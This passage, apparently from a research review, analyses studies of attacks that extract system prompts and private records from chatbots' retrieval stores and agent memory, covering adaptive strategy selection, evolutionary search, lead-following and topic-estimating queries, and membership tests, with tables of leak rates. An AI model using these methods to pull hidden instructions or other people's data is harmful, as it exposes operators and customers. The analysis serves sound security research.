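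Their attacker is a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and send messages to other models. It has 28 strategies, written in advance by the researchers. Half use one message and half extend over several turns. The strategies stay fixed during an attack, and the agent learns only which one to use next. It does so with an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for choosing between options whose success rates are unknown. Each strategy *s* gets the score

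$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The constant *c*, here √2, sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The agent uses whichever strategy has the highest score. The second term is a bonus for strategies that the agent has seldom tried, and it shrinks as evidence about them builds up.

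Suppose someone uses three strategies in ten attempts to extract the system prompt from the pharmacy's chatbot, and counts an attempt as successful if the answer reveals some of the prompt.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The rule selects C, although C failed in its only trial, because one failure is little evidence. If C fails again, its score drops to 1.55 and B, now at 1.60, is next. A has the best record but is tried later, because the attacker already knows the most about it.

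This formula probably doesn't drive the results in *Just Ask*. It gives every untried strategy an unlimited bonus, so an agent following it must try all 28 strategies before repeating a successful one, but the controlled comparisons stop at ten attempts or fewer. The agent also reasons about the target before it writes each message, and its judgement, or the order of the list, may have decided which strategies came first. The experiments therefore test the agent as a whole.

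### What adaptive choice adds

Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of the agent mattered by attacking Claude Sonnet 4 with four versions of the agent, allowing 3, 5 or 10 attempts. The score is the highest semantic similarity between any recovered text and the real system prompt.

| Attacker | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
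| One strategy throughout | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Adaptive choice | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

Repeating the plain request did not improve results, but it was still the best of the four methods when three attempts were allowed. Adaptive choice did better only with five attempts.

Choosing approaches at random scored 0.867 with ten attempts, the same score that adaptive choice reached with five. Most of the improvement over the plain request therefore seems to come from trying different approaches, while adapting reduces the number of attempts needed. The gap of 0.022 between random and adaptive choice at ten attempts is small enough to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues report no spread for this test, which covers a single model, but in another of their experiments the scores from repeated runs had standard deviations of up to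 0.15.

Repeating the plain request did not improve the results for Claude Sonnet 4, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that asking again more than doubled the success rate. The two experiments had different starting points. Most of the 2024 models disclosed nothing when first asked, which left a lot of room for improvement on a second request. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the plain request with a description already fairly close to its prompt, and gave much the same description when asked again. The test on Claude therefore measures how much detail other strategies add to that description, not whether persistence can overcome a refusal.

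The adaptive agent did less well against earlier methods than its design would suggest. Zheng and colleagues gave each method three attempts to recover a known 1,168-token system prompt from four models. The methods included output2prompt, a model trained to reconstruct a prompt from ordinary answers.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
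| *Just Ask* | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| output2prompt | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

Raccoon's handwritten requests scored higher on three of the four models, though only slightly on Claude, and had the best average, 0.84 against 0.76 for *Just Ask*. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that their agent held up better on GPT-4o, the most resistant model. Its score was 3% lower there than on DeepSeek V3, while Raccoon's was 26% lower. That comparison slightly understates the agent's decline, because the agent scored highest on Gemini Flash, and its GPT-4o score was 10% below that.

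Three attempts also test adaptation poorly, because the agent sees at most two answers before its last try. Zheng and colleagues point out that their agent can adopt Raccoon's requests as extra strategies.

In a separate test on six models, Zheng and colleagues compared the full agent with a version without the list of strategies and the selection rule. Each version had five attempts per run, and they ran everything three times.

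| Target | Without strategies | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |

The full agent scored higher than the unguided agent on five models and lower on Mistral Large, for an average gain of 10.6%. Variation between runs could easily explain the differences for all models except Qwen and Llama. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the unguided agent lacked the researchers' list of things to try but could still read a refusal and try something else.

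### Checking a guess without the ground truth

A real attacker can't compute similarity to a prompt they have never seen, so Zheng and colleagues use agreement between answers instead. Their consistency score averages the similarity between answers to the same strategy and the similarity between answers to different strategies. They reason that a model should describe real instructions the same way each time, while invented instructions should vary.

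In conversations where the researchers knew the prompt, consistency correlated with similarity to the real text at 0.94. This supports using consistency to decide when to stop, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Both measures tend to change in the same direction as a conversation goes on, which is enough to make them correlate. The same encoder also produces both, so a quirk in how it represents this type of text affects both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement between attempts rather than accuracy, and they rely on it for their much larger survey of commercial models.

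A model can also consistently describe instructions it doesn't have. In another controlled test, Zheng and colleagues gave four models from late 2025 system prompts that consisted mostly of general principles, such as being helpful and honest, and lists of things to refuse. With no instruction to keep the prompt private, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.72 to the original, ranging from 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most commercial assistants follow such rules anyway and would probably describe them without a system prompt. Repeating the attack without the prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from disclosure.

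### Longer campaigns and newer models

A model can't guess a random string, so if one planted in its prompt appears in an answer, the model has disclosed it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three such secrets in a system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An answer's score rose by 0.30 for each secret it contained, by 0.10 for the chatbot's assigned name, and by 0.05 for any run of seven or more words copied from the prompt.

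The attacker in this study used evolutionary search. In each round, a language model wrote ten requests, sent them and scored the answers. It then rewrote the most successful requests, looked for patterns in what the chatbot refused, and reserved some attempts for approaches it had rarely used. A partial leak could be very informative. In one campaign, a single revision raised a request's score from 0.10 to 0.95.

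Without added defences, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed everything within ten rounds, or 100 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance weakened in steps, and it disclosed all three secrets in one answer after 300 rounds, or 3,000 requests. An experiment limited to ten attempts could have missed both results.

The comparison between models is less reliable, because Deep and colleagues had each model attack itself. Claude may have held out longer because it resisted better, or because it was worse at writing attacks. The study also lacks a control in which an attacker sends the same number of varied requests without learning from the answers, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from adaptation. Every request started a new conversation, which rules out any effect of earlier turns on the chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing,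 though the scoring is mechanical and leaves little room for judgement.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* covers far more models, including some of the newest. Each of the 363 models received a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, attacked the models and kept working on those it had not yet broken. An attack counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in an answer.

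The code leaked from 296 models, and 50 did not reveal it. Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for the test. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked the code despite the instruction to protect it, which agrees with the findings of Deep and colleagues. The models that did not reveal the code include several of the strongest of autumn 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

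The order of the attacks gives some idea of how much adapting them helped. The agent first sent ready-made requests to one model after another, which produced 234 of the 296 leaks. Two more came from techniques it found in published research. It then worked unattended for about five and a half hours, devising variations that produced leaks from another 59 models. Fixed requests worked on about two thirds of the models that the agent could test, and further search raised the share to 86%.

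At least 272 of the study's 300 successes, which include those on four models added later, took a single message, so long conversations mattered little. The agent persisted across conversations, using what it learned from one to decide what to try in the next, whereas the follow-up that worked on GPT-4 in 2024 came within the same conversation.

After that, about 2,700 further conversations, mainly with models that had not yet leaked, produced only one more leak. They involved 68 models, with about 40 conversations each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 87% of the models would have leaked within 40 attempts. The chance of success against the resistant models must therefore have been much lower, at least with this attacker and these approaches. A stronger attacking model might do better than the inexpensive one in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

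Protecting the code also does not show that the whole system prompt is safe. A model could refuse to reveal the 16-character code and still paraphrase every other instruction, and that would count as a success for the model in the study.

### Longer and more structured prompts

Much of this evidence comes from system prompts that are shorter or simpler than those of commercial services. When Li and colleagues tested the effect of length on GPT-4o with their 150 prompts, a standard attack recovered less of the prompts on all five measures as they grew longer and more structured. The attack also did worse when a script showed the attacker only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or tool calls, as many agents do.

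Their own attack adapts in a more directed way than *Just Ask*. It starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, works on one part at a time, and aims each question at what is still missing. It stops when answers contain no new words and starts over when the apparent progress seems to be made up by the chatbot. The table compares its average scores out of 100 with those of a direct request and of output2prompt.

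| Attack | Semantic similarity | Structural keywords recovered | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, part by part | 75.1 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Direct request | 49.8 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| output2prompt | 41.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Adaptation improved recovery of meaning and of keywords such as tool names and rules, but not of exact wording. Even the best attack missed more than two thirds of the keywords on average. Output2prompt's similarity score of 41 probably means little, since the method recovered almost none of the keywords.

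The longest prompts in this test came from public collections of leaked prompts. Li and colleagues installed the text themselves and compared the results with it, so the test doesn't depend on whether the leaked copies are genuine. But a model's training data may have included a public prompt, and the model could then reproduce parts of it from training rather than from its context window. This would make extraction look easier than it is for a private prompt.

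One example from Li and colleagues is a prompt for a warehouse stock-control bot. The adaptive attack recovered every structural keyword, including the names of the bot's three functions and the rule to check expected demand when fewer than ten units remain. It also added duties that were not in the original, such as weighing the reliability of suppliers and complying with regulations. The keyword score was still 100 because it measures only how many of the original keywords were recovered. The researchers could identify the additions by checking the original prompt, but an attacker could not have told them from the real instructions.

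## Controlled experiments on retrieval stores and agent memory

A system prompt is in the context window every time the chatbot answers, so an attacker only has to get the model to reproduce it. With a retrieval store, each question brings only a few passages into the window. To copy the store, an attacker must repeatedly get the search to fetch passages they haven't seen and then get the model to reproduce them.

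### Reaching passages and reproducing them

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* states the task formally. A document *d* from the store *D* counts as extracted if some answer *r* contains a near copy of it:

$$\mathrm{dist}(d, \phi(r)) \leq \tau$$

Here $\phi(r)$ is the part of the answer that appears to quote a document. The distance is the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other, relative to their length. The experiments use τ = 0.1, which tolerates changes to about a tenth of the characters. After *n* questions, the attacker's total is

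$$E_n = \left|\{d \in D : \mathrm{dist}(d, \phi(r_i)) \leq \tau \text{ for some } i \leq n\}\right|$$

Coverage is this total divided by the number of documents in the store. A document that appears in ten answers counts once, so repeating a successful question does not increase coverage.

In this framework, one part of each message steers the search and another asks the model to repeat what the search found. The request to repeat can stay the same throughout an attack because the model and its instructions don't change. Adaptive querying matters mainly for the part that steers the search, which has to keep changing to reach new passages.

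*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. It ran six earlier attacks, with 200 questions each, on four public collections of scientific, medical, financial and company texts. The main tests covered six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The bge-large-en-v1.5 encoder matched questions to passages.

Their measure of reach is the number of different passages the search fetched, as a share of the most that 200 questions could fetch. Reproduction is the share of questions whose answer repeated at least one fetched passage, with a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5. Leakage is the number of different passages that leaked, as a share of the same maximum as reach. It turned out to be close to a simple product:

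$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{reach} \times \text{reproduction}$$

The table shows this for two attacks from 2024, RAG-Thief and *Pirates of the RAG*, on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

| Attack and model | Reach | Reproduction | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pirates of the RAG*, Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| *Pirates of the RAG*, GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
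| *Pirates of the RAG*, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4% | 61.0% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| RAG-Thief, GPT-5.1 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| RAG-Thief, DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 64.4% |

*Pirates of the RAG* reached most of the possible passages on all three models, but DeepSeek-V3 seldom reproduced them. RAG-Thief, by contrast, did best on DeepSeek-V3 and failed on GPT-5.1. An attack's result on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, even with the same store.

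The two factors are not always independent. On the medical collection, RAG-Thief reached 39% to 44% of the maximum on three models that reproduced text in almost every answer, and 26% to 30% on the other three, which did so in about half of their answers or fewer. RAG-Thief builds new questions from the text it has already obtained, so it has less to build on when a model reproduces little. *Pirates of the RAG* showed no such pattern.

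These percentages are shares of the passages fetched, not of the whole store. At the pharmacy, 200 questions can fetch at most 800 passages. Leakage of 88.3% would give the attacker up to about 706 passages, which is 35% of a store of 2,000 but 0.35% of a store of 200,000.

### How answers guide the next question

An attacker who doesn't know what the store contains can base new questions on topics mentioned in earlier answers, as the pharmacy's customer did in going from insulin to refrigerated stock to the northern depot. The attacker retrieves more of the store this way, until new questions mostly return passages the attacker has already seen.

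This slowdown doesn't show that the customer has found everything. Suppose the store also contains passages on pet medicines, and none of the passages on insulin, deliveries or depots mentions animals. The customer could follow every lead and never find the passages on pet medicines. An attack therefore needs a way to jump to unrelated subjects as well as follow leads.

The attacks from 2024 automated this loop in different ways. RAG-Thief had a language model continue the passages it had found, then used the continuations to search again. *Pirates of the RAG* used an open language model and an encoder to explore keywords, and tried to maximise its estimated coverage of the store. It had to estimate coverage because an outsider doesn't know how large the store is.

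*External Data Extraction Attacks* reports that asking each time about whatever is furthest from the documents already retrieved worked even worse than choosing text at random. Encoders produce vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and most directions in that space correspond to no document, so a question far from the known documents is usually far from the unknown ones too. The search still has to return something, and it may well return the same documents again.

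The same study gives a simple model of when following leads beats random exploration. In the model, random exploration approximately follows the random-coverage formula, while following leads finds a constant number of new passages per question until none are left. If that number is 3 for the pharmacy, random exploration is ahead after 100 questions, with about 363 passages to 300. The two methods are even after about 303 questions, and by question 500 following leads is ahead, with 1,500 passages to 1,264.

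### An attack on a store of 1,000 records

The researchers then tested SECRET, an attack that combines both methods. First, language models write and score candidate requests until one makes the target reproduce its documents. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, this preparation took fewer than 16 questions on average. The attack then keeps that request fixed and alternates between text from unrelated public sources, which may reach a new part of the store, and text similar to a document already found, which tends to retrieve that document's neighbours.

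Each test store held 1,000 records, drawn at random from either the Enron emails or HealthcareMagic, a public collection of exchanges between patients and doctors. The encoder was again bge-large-en-v1.5, and each question fetched ten records. The attack therefore needed at least 100 questions to see the whole store, and it was allowed about 300. The table gives coverage of the medical store at that point. In half the tests, the system prompt also included an instruction not to repeat retrieved text.

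| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECRET, no instruction | 36.5% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| RAG-Thief, no instruction | 0% | 25.0% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
| SECRET, with instruction | 34.0% | 48.1% | 45.7% | 49.4% |
| RAG-Thief, with instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best other earlier attack, with instruction | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 17.8% |

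RAG-Thief came within four points of SECRET on DeepSeek-V3 without the instruction, but recovered nothing from any model when the instruction was present. Much of SECRET's advantage in the second case comes from its preparation, which let it adapt its request to the target, while RAG-Thief used a simple fixed request. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much better SECRET is at reaching new records.

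A separate test on GPT-4o mini compared versions of the attack with different parts included. With the adapted request and random outside text alone, the attack covered 32.5% of the medical store. Following leads alone gave 42.0%, and combining the two gave 52.2%. Giving priority to the most unusual finds raised the figure to 54.2%, but that gain is too small to mean much. The complete attack had scored only 45.7% and 48.3% against the same model in the main experiment, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

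Against Gemini without the instruction, SECRET's coverage was 28.6% after 100 questions and 49.1% after 300, well below the 63% and 95% that the random-coverage formula predicts for a store of this size. Gemini never refused in that test, so refusals can't explain the shortfall. Random text probably fetched the same records repeatedly instead of a random selection from the store. The yield also fell, from about 2.9 new records per question in the first 100 questions to about one in the next 200, so the study's own model, which assumes a constant yield, is too optimistic.

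Because both collections are public, the models might have seen them in training. The researchers checked this by running SECRET on the same models without a store and recovered nothing, so the records in the main tests must have come from the context window.

The study says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused earlier attacks nearly 100% of the time even without the instruction in its system prompt, but the study's table gives refusal rates between 0% and 45%. The claim that other attacks extracted nothing from Claude holds only with the instruction, because one earlier attack recovered 11.1% of the store without it.

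### Estimating which topics the store contains

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, tried to improve the choice of questions by estimating how topics are distributed in the store. Their attack, also called ALDEN, collects keywords from the answers and groups similar ones into topics. Each topic gets a weight according to how many keywords belong to it. The attacker then drafts several questions on topics that are far apart in meaning, and gives each draft *j* the score

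$$s_j = w_j\,(1 - o_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the combined weight of the topics in the question and $o_j$ is its greatest overlap in topics with any earlier question. Suppose a draft about deliveries to the pharmacy has a weight of 0.5 but overlaps 0.8 with an earlier question, which gives a score of 0.10. A draft about refrigerated stock has a weight of only 0.2 but an overlap of 0.1, and scores 0.18. The attacker asks about refrigerated stock.

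Lyu and colleagues also describe a rule that should reduce the weight of topics the attacker has visited often. As printed, the rule sets the new weights to $P + \lambda^{\tau}P$, where λ is 0.9 and τ is the number of rounds so far. This formula multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can't move a rarely visited topic above a frequently visited one. If the attack avoids repetition, that must come mainly from the overlap term and the choice of distant topics.

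The experiments used the medical exchanges, the Enron emails and a set of synthetic financial documents. The system retrieved three passages for each question, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the encoder, and each attack could send 250 questions. The target models were Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 72B and one that Lyu and colleagues call ChatGPT-4. The table shows results for Llama 2 on the medical store when the attackers knew the subject and sought personal data such as phone numbers.

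| Attack | All passages | Different passages | Personal details | Questions that leaked any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requests (TGTB) | 650 | 103 | 88 | 12.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 316 | 316 | 15 | 4.8% |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 445 | 445 | 29 | 8.8% |
| ALDEN | 1,099 | 574 | 349 | 62.0% |

The fixed requests made the model reproduce plenty of text, but mostly the same text each time. ALDEN extracted more distinct passages than the best earlier attack, *Pirates of the RAG*, on every store and model (574 to 711, compared with 385 to 609). The gap in personal details is far larger, partly because ALDEN is designed to extract them, while *Pirates of the RAG* collects any passage.

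Knowing the subject in advance did not help ALDEN find more passages. It found slightly more on all three models when it started from general topics instead of medical ones, with a total of 594 for Llama 2. An attacker can apparently learn what a store is about early in the attack.

In one test on the medical store, ALDEN found 590 different passages when it chose topics far apart, compared with 392 when it chose them at random. Estimating the topic distribution also helped, since the attack found 450 passages with varied topics but no estimate, about as many as *Pirates of the RAG*. Giving the attacker the true distribution improved only slightly on the estimate.

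These counts are hard to convert into coverage because Lyu and colleagues don't state how many passages they put in each store. 574 exchanges would be less than 0.3% of the full medical collection, which has about 200,000, but 57% of a store of 1,000, the size used in the tests of SECRET.

With three passages retrieved per question, 250 questions can retrieve at most 750 passages. ALDEN's total is 1,099, and the paper doesn't explain the excess. The count may treat several fragments of one passage as separate finds, in which case the figure for different passages could also be too high.

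### Ordinary-looking questions

These attacks all ask the model to repeat what is in its context window, which makes their messages fairly easy to recognise. IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), instead picks concepts related to the store's likely contents and asks questions about them that a normal user might ask. It collects the knowledge in the answers, whatever their wording.

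In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, IKEA's leakage ranged from 1% to 31% of the possible maximum across models and collections, usually well below the best attack's. Its reach was higher, at 14% to 68%, which means that many of its questions fetched new passages that the chatbot did not repeat closely. The leakage scores probably understate what a user would learn, because ROUGE-L misses facts that the chatbot paraphrases.

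This kind of disclosure can happen without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks a medical assistant about common side effects of radiation therapy. The system retrieves confidential records along with general information, and its answer includes details that identify a patient. An experiment that counts only deliberate extraction would miss accidental disclosures like this one.

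### Testing whether a document is present

A user can also learn what a store covers without obtaining any of its text. Someone who already has a copy of a document can test whether the chatbot has access to it, which researchers call a membership inference attack. *External Data Extraction Attacks* describes several versions. In the simplest, the attacker asks the chatbot directly. In others, the attacker compares the chatbot's answers with the document, asks natural questions that only someone with the document could answer, or blanks out words in the document and checks whether the chatbot can supply them.

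The evidence comes from comparing the chatbot with a model that doesn't have the store. Suppose a customer has a supplier's product notes and writes ten questions about them. An ordinary model answers three correctly from general knowledge. If the pharmacy's chatbot gets nine right, the notes are very probably in its store, because a model with a 30% chance on each question would do that well only about once in 7,000 tries. If it gets four right, the customer has learned almost nothing, because the same model would get four or more right about 35% of the time.

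Even nine correct answers don't prove that this document is in the store, because the pharmacy may have the same facts from another source. A negative result is ambiguous too, because the document may be in the store but outside the user's retrieval scope.

The main limit of such tests is that the user must already have the document or know a good deal about it. The tests can confirm a suspicion about a contract or a patient record, but they can't uncover a document the user doesn't know about. An attacker could also use them to check whether extracted text is real, since outsiders can't compare it with the store itself. SECRET suggests this use, though it found that its four target models reproduced only documents that were in the context window.

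### Comparing answers with a model that lacks the store

The same comparison can reveal which parts of an answer came from the store, even if the user has no document to start from. A chatbot usually mixes retrieved facts with general knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, send each question both to the chatbot and to an ordinary language model, and split the two answers into sentences. They turn every sentence into a vector. For each chatbot sentence, with vector $v_i$, they find the most similar sentence in the other answer:

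$$S_i = \max_{j}\, \cos(v_i, u_j)$$

where the $u_j$ are the vectors of the ordinary model's sentences. A low score means that the ordinary model wrote nothing similar, so the sentence probably came from the store.

If the customer asks how to store insulin, both models will recommend refrigerating it. Only the pharmacy's chatbot will add that the pharmacy keeps its insulin with the refrigerated stock, and this sentence will get a low score.

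Sentences with different meanings can have similar vectors, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe". A second model therefore checks whether the ordinary model's closest sentence contradicts or implies the chatbot's sentence. A contradiction lowers the score, and an implication raises it. A small neural network then uses the adjusted score to decide whether the chatbot's sentence came from the store.

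Chen and colleagues tested this on the medical exchanges, the Enron emails and a collection of questions on mixed subjects. They asked 30 questions per store, and each question retrieved three passages. The chatbots ran on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B or GPT-4o. The method found 91% to 95% of the copied sentences in answers about medicine or company emails, and 77% to 83% in answers on mixed subjects. When GPT-4o compared the two answers directly, it found 60% to 65%. When it checked only the chatbot's answer for signs of private content, it found 19% to 59%.

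Chen and colleagues call these figures extraction success rates, but they are shares of the copied sentences in the answers. They don't measure coverage of the stores, since 30 questions could fetch at most 90 passages from each. The test was probably small, because the published scores for the medical store match finding 28 of 30 copied sentences with three false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network using information that an attacker would lack. They labelled each sentence by checking whether it appeared in the retrieved passages. An attacker, who can't see those passages, would have to train on a store of their own, which may behave differently.

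An attacker usually doesn't know which model the chatbot runs on either, but this seems to matter less. When Chen and colleagues compared a Llama 2 chatbot with a different ordinary model, the share of copied sentences they found in the medical answers fell only from 93% to between 87% and 89%. The wording of the questions mattered more. The share dropped to 50% without the half of each question that asked the chatbot to include retrieved context.

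A low similarity score shows that the ordinary model didn't produce the sentence, but the sentence could still come from the system prompt, or the chatbot could have made it up. Over many questions, however, the subjects on which the two models' answers keep differing give a rough outline of the store.

### From small test stores to real ones

In the tests of SECRET, each question could fetch 10 of the store's 1,000 records. If the store held 100,000 records and each question still fetched 10, 300 questions could fetch at most 3% of it, and reaching the 49% that SECRET recovered from the small store would take at least 4,900 questions. The results therefore show that small stores, such as a product manual or the documents behind a customised chatbot, are at risk, but they don't suggest that someone could quickly copy a large company archive.

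The cost and time required would not stop most attackers. Lyu and colleagues report model charges of about two cents for 250 questions, and one round of ALDEN took 20 to 26 seconds on average, so a complete attack would take under two hours. An operator's limit on the number of questions is a more serious obstacle, but in these experiments the researchers set the limit themselves. Zhang and colleagues chose 200 partly because a longer series might alert an operator.

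The test stores also had no access control, so the attacker could search every record. In a company where staff can search only their own department's files, an employee using the same attack could copy only those files.

Some real stores may be easier to explore than the test stores. Picking 1,000 emails at random from about half a million breaks up most conversations, so when an email refers to an earlier one, the earlier one is often missing. A real archive would contain both emails, which should help attacks that follow leads, although none of these experiments tested this.

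Many applications rewrite a user's question into several versions before searching, to find better matches. Zhang and colleagues found that this increased the reach of the attacks and narrowed the differences between them, because the rewriting improved badly chosen questions. It can therefore help unskilled attackers as well as ordinary customers.

### Agent memory

Agent memory can leak much as a retrieval store can, because many applications search the saved records for those most similar to the new question. To copy the memory, a user likewise has to reach new records and get the model to reproduce them. The main difference is that the records may describe other people.

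Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot saves every exchange so that it can reuse answers that worked. A customer asks whether evening deliveries are possible, and the search fetches four similar past requests. If all customers share one memory, these may include other people's addresses and medicines. With a separate memory for each customer, the search can return only that customer's own history, so even a perfect extraction attack would reveal little that they hadn't already told the chatbot. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, separates leaks to outsiders from failures of internal access control, and notes that the two can occur together. Both occur with a shared memory when the application gives the model a record that this customer should not see and the model repeats it.

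The experiments on medical exchanges are the closest comparison to a shared memory, since each record is a conversation between a patient and a doctor. SECRET recovered between 34% and 49% of 1,000 such records with about 300 questions. A shared memory of about the same size could leak a similar share if the application saves whole conversations and searches them in the same way. An application that saves short summaries would reveal less of the wording, but a summary can still contain a name and a diagnosis.

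Some features of an agent's memory should make it easier to explore than a document store. The saved records are mostly customer questions, and an attacker can write similar questions without knowing anything about the pharmacy's internal documents. New records also arrive every day, so someone who has recovered most of the memory can return later and find more.

However, the application may save the attacker's questions too. A question about evening deliveries is most similar to the attacker's own earlier questions about evening deliveries, so after four of them, those records could fill all four places in the search results. An attacker who keeps exploring one subject would then mostly recover their own words. They would have to change subjects more often than with a document store, which their questions don't change.

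## Observations of deployed chatbots

Someone who questions a commercial chatbot usually has no copy of its actual instructions to compare with the output, so a claim that the chatbot leaked them needs other evidence that the text is genuine.

### A survey of 41 commercial models

*Just Ask* also contains a large survey made without the ground truth. In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues used their adaptive agent on 41 models released since December 2024, with up to 20 attempts at each. Twelve were closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Another 23 were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The other six were fine-tunes, existing models that members of the public had trained further.

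Zheng and colleagues had no real prompts to compare against, so they counted an extraction as successful if the consistency score, which measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, reached 0.7. All 41 models passed. They chose that threshold after examining the scores, and fewer models pass at higher thresholds: 37 at 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85.

Closed models took an average of 4.8 turns to disclose their hidden context, open-weight models 2.4 and fine-tunes 1.3. Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of the 41 models did so after a single request. They probably counted turns differently for the two results, because if 33 models took one turn each, the other eight would have needed about ten or eleven each to produce the published averages. A consistency score requires at least two answers to one strategy and one answer to another, so an attacker who gets a description at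 the first attempt still has to ask again to check it.

Zheng and colleagues link the extra turns needed for closed models to their developers' investment in safety. The number of turns may also reflect how readily a model describes itself, which differs from how well it protects hidden text.

Despite the 100% success rate, the researchers classed 28 of the extractions (68%) as weak, 12 (29%) as strong and only one (2%), from xAI's Grok, as verbatim. A strong result contained specific rules and their order of priority, while a weak one contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

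In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a model names its developer, describes itself as helpful, harmless and honest, and adds that it declines harmful requests. In a second answer, it says much the same in different words. The two answers have a similarity of 0.891, and Zheng and colleagues treat this as a successful extraction with high confidence, although neither answer contains anything that would be new to someone who had used a few chatbots.

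### Disclosure or learned self-description

The survey may have recorded what models learned in training to say about themselves. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models through their APIs, the interfaces that other programs use. A company that builds a chatbot on an API normally writes the system prompt itself. If neither the API user nor the provider supplies one, the model has no developer's instructions to disclose. It can still answer questions about its guidelines, and may do so the same way every time.

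How much consistent answers should persuade anyone depends on how likely they would be under each explanation. With *E* for the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E)}{P(\text{learned} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{real})}{P(E \mid \text{learned})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{learned})}$$

Suppose an observer thinks a chatbot's description of its system prompt is equally likely to come from a real prompt or from training. If the probability of consistent answers is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, seeing them raises the probability of a real prompt only from 50% to 51%. Further consistent answers add little, because a model can also repeat a well-learned description consistently.

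The survey contains some direct evidence that models learn their answers in training. Eleven of the 41 models (27%) named the wrong developer, and five of those named OpenAI. When Zheng and colleagues tried several strategies on the eleven, six never gave the right name, which shows that a model can be consistently wrong. The researchers attribute the errors to training data that included the output of other companies' models. A provider has little reason to tell its own model that a rival made it, so at least the wrong names probably came from training.

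The same doubt applies to Zheng and colleagues' conclusions about the content of system prompts. They analysed 46 extracted texts, made up of the 41 and five more from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Of these, 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% truthfulness. They interpret this as near-universal adoption of the same principles. They may well be right, but the models could have learned the principles in training rather than from their system prompts.

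Anyone with enough computing power could determine whether the survey extracted hidden text from the open-weight models by asking the same questions without a system prompt, the control that Jiang and colleagues used. If a model gave the same description, the survey had not extracted hidden text from it.

The objection doesn't invalidate the whole survey, because some of the 41 were finished products with their own instructions, such as Perplexity's search assistant. The 12 strong results may also contain real rules, but specific detail doesn't prove this, since models sometimes add convincing duties that aren't in their prompts.

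### Comparisons with known prompts

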